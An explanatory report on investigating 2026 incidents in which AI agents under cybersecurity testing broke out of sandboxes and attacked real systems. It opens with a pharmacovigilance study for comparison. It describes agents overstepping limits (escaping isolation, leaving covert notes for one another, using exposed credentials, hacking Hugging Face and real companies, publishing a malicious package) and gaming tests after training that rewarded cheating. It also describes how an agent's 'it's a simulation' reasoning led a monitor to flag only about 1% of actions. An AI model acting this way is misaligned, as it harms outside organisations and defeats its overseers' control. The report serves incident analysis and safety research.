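The work is slow, and the FDA now receives more than two million reports a year. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, tested whether AI agents could help. They used 215 FDA reports containing 1,562 drug-reaction pairs. One agent searched the medical literature, and another checked whether the drug's label already listed the reaction. A third decided whether an observer could see or measure the reaction, and a fourth weighed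 the case as a whole. A junior human assessor read the agents' output and set the scores. A junior assessor also set the reference scores, which a senior expert reviewed.

The final agent-assisted categories matched the experts' for 79.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.587. The experts rated 867 of the pairs "doubtful", so a system that always answered "doubtful" would have matched them 55.5% of the time, which makes the 79.4% less impressive than it sounds. Agreement was weakest on alternative causes, where kappa was 0.269. The agent-assisted scores were lower than the experts' for 205 pairs and higher for 23.

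The two sides agreed perfectly on five questions, but only because both scored every pair 0. One of these questions was whether the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again. The reports rarely contain such details, and neither side rated any pair "definite". One report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs. Lopez and colleagues conclude that the system can support experts but not replace them. Better agents would not fix the lack of detail in the reports, but investigators of AI incidents have much more detail to work with, as a series of break-ins in 2026 showed.

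### How the break-ins came to light

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in an environment with no direct internet access. The agents could reach an internal store of software packages, which they used to leave one another notes and later to get online. Some of them guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account on 26 August. The dates below come from these two documents, OpenAI's accompanying technical report, and Anthropic's two disclosures.

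| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system during a test, and Anthropic does not notice |
| April | The earliest of three more Anthropic incidents takes place, also unnoticed |
| 12 May | An OpenAI agent leaves a note for other agents in the package store |
| About 26 May | OpenAI agents reach the internet, and an internal team sees some of this activity |
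| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the notes, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI repairs the store and resumes testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents get out by a new route and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion |
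| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its own logs and finds three incidents |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses them |
| 6 August | News organisations report the Meta case |
| 9 September | Anthropic describes a fourth incident and a much larger search |

OpenAI and Hugging Face had been investigating different parts of the same event until OpenAI linked the two investigations through a shared identifier. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

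OpenAI then reviewed millions of past runs. By 28 July it had found that its agents had also used exposed logins for four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other tests. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day before the disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

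OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of these runs, or about one run in 23,500. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application after its assigned target had shut down. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

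That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the January case only in August, while gathering material for the evaluator METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. Anthropic reports that this second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

A model that reviews logs can be misled by the agent's written reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the agent's reasoning that everything was a simulation. Without that reasoning in the transcript, it flagged about 50%.

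Meta's case had the same origin as Anthropic's, because both companies had used test environments from the firm Irregular, which left internet access open by mistake. Irregular called it the "exact same" issue, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The incident at the UK's AI Security Institute was different because its testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

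### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other high-risk industries to sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. The last column here applies that framework to OpenAI's account.

| Cause | What it covers | Records that help identify it | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools) | Change logs, system documentation, the system prompt, scaffolding logs | Training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating |
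| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | User prompts, pages and messages the agent read, tool versions and errors | 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' notes were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out an action properly | The agent's written reasoning and its actions | One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems, then treated another agent's "GO" as permission |

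The groups form a chain in which flaws in the system and the situation lead to an error by the agent, which leads to harm. "Cognitive" describes what goes wrong in the agent's observable behaviour and does not imply that it has a mind. The framework is useful because each group points to a different repair. A developer can change the training or the scaffolding, while a company that uses the agent can change the task or remove a tool.

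Without the logs, investigators often can't tell the groups apart. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot case, the public record doesn't show whether the assistant failed to recognise the email's hidden instruction as hostile or recognised it and followed it anyway. Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences. The model's reasoning is useful evidence for all three groups, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

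Pooling makes it harder to keep this evidence. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers had agreements that developers would not store any. A rare behaviour may take months to show up as a signal, and by then the logs behind the first report could have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that developers extend when an investigation needs it. A pool should probably ask members to save the full logs of each incident on the day they report it.

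### Rerunning the incident

Rerunning a model is like giving a patient the drug again, and Anthropic's investigators did it hundreds of times. They cut a transcript off just before a harmful action, changed one element, and let the same model continue. If the rerun lasted more than one step, a second model simulated the tools' replies. A third model judged whether the agent still took the action.

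With Opus 4.7, they wanted to know why the model had attacked a real company.

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model still accessed the real company's system | Reruns in which it changed data, scanned the system or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
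| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a difference, but more proof that the company was real made almost none. The model had already described the company as real in its reasoning, but it had not checked whether the attack was authorised. Clearer rules about permission are therefore a more promising remedy than more realistic warnings.

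Mythos 5 reacted differently. Adding signs of a real network just before it committed to publishing the package raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about as often, in roughly 45% of reruns. Only an explicit statement that the connection led to the live internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

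These experiments changed Anthropic's assessment. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool result on its own, classed 79% as coming from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

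A developer can also rerun part of the training. In Mythos 5's final training, Anthropic left out some exercises that reward a model for giving up on impossible tasks, partly because they seemed to make it lazy. Researchers then resumed the training from a midpoint with a broader set of alignment exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake, although it found no single root cause for the behaviour.

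### What a rerun can miss

One rerun is weak evidence, because the same model can act differently each time. The unreleased research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and in July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign. But when investigators restarted the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. At that rate, there is a 57% chance that it won't back off in any of ten reruns, and it takes 53 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it back off at least once.

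Simulated tools differ from real ones, and a rerun that starts halfway through also includes everything the agent did before that point. An agent that has already begun an attack may simply continue it, as Anthropic saw in Mythos 5. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the attack in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Sometimes the model is no longer available. By 25 July, OpenAI had shut down the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in and moved it to restricted storage. That was a sensible precaution, but outsiders can now repeat the experiment only with OpenAI's help. Ezell and colleagues propose secure access programmes that would let investigators use the exact version involved, with its original settings. Replaying an old transcript with a newer model is a poor substitute, because it has to continue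 from decisions it might never have made.

Test awareness may be the hardest problem. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking test, with no solution inside the permitted area, and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake, so the result can't show what it would do if it thought the situation was real. The test software also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are more useful for comparing models than for estimating risk.

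### Acting, and checking that it worked

Once regulators have confirmed a reaction, they can change a drug's label, restrict its use or withdraw it. Similarly, an AI developer can retrain a model or block an action, and companies using the model can remove a permission. They can test a remedy in reruns before adopting it. The fading reminder, for example, suggests that a single warning at the start of a long job might not be enough.

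Incident reports still matter after a repair. For its first repair, in early July, OpenAI closed the route its agents had used to get out and removed their credentials, then restarted the tests. A day later, the agents had found another way out. The repair had fixed one vulnerability but had not changed the behaviour. The people running a pool should therefore monitor related behaviours as well as the one they set out to fix.

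The pool also needs to cover enough sessions after a fix to show whether it worked. By the rule of three, if a model misused credentials three times per 100,000 sessions before the fix, 100,000 sessions without a report would be fairly good evidence of improvement. Reports may also fall because users have lost interest in reporting, so members should check a sample of logs.

### Would a pool have found the pattern sooner?

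A pool that relied on spontaneous reports would have received nothing about Anthropic's incidents, because Anthropic, Irregular and the two victims that Anthropic reached were all unaware of them. OpenAI is the exception, because one of its teams had seen agents leaving notes and reaching the internet by late May, eight weeks before the public disclosure.

Leaving a sealed test environment belongs on the short list of behaviours for individual review. If OpenAI had reported it in May and other developers had searched their logs as quickly as Anthropic did in July, the January and April cases could have come to light in early June. This assumes a lot, because OpenAI's own security leaders did not grasp the significance of the notes even in July, so the report might have described nothing more alarming than misuse of a package store. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, had it been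 running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, so faster escalation inside the company would have helped Hugging Face more than any pool of incident data.

Comparing models would have added little, because several developers' models behaved similarly. Anthropic's and Meta's incidents involved the same test supplier, so two reports with a field for the supplier would have revealed more than a ratio. The way incidents were categorised would also have mattered. OpenAI's agents broke out through an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's used a connection that someone had left open. These count as the same kind of event if the category is "entered an outside system without permission", but not if it is "escaped from a sandbox".

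One disclosure, followed by searches of other companies' logs, revealed the pattern. A pool could make such searches routine by sending every member the same distributed query as soon as a reviewer confirms a serious case, instead of leaving each company to decide whether the news applies to it.

### Tests and ordinary use

None of these searches gives a rate for ordinary deployments. The developers had told the models to hack something, had often set tasks that were impossible or became impossible, and had switched off safeguards that customers' agents normally have. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic estimates that the filters on its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and that the automatic checks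 in Claude Code would have prevented two. Both companies are assessing their own products, and neither estimate is based on observing customers' use.

The behaviour also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave models simulated jobs in software and data engineering that they could not finish without breaking out of a sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to break out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Mythos 5.1 in none. It is unknown how often real jobs put an agent in that position. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts came mainly from testing, training and other internal work, so companies such as Uber would have to search their own session logs to find out.
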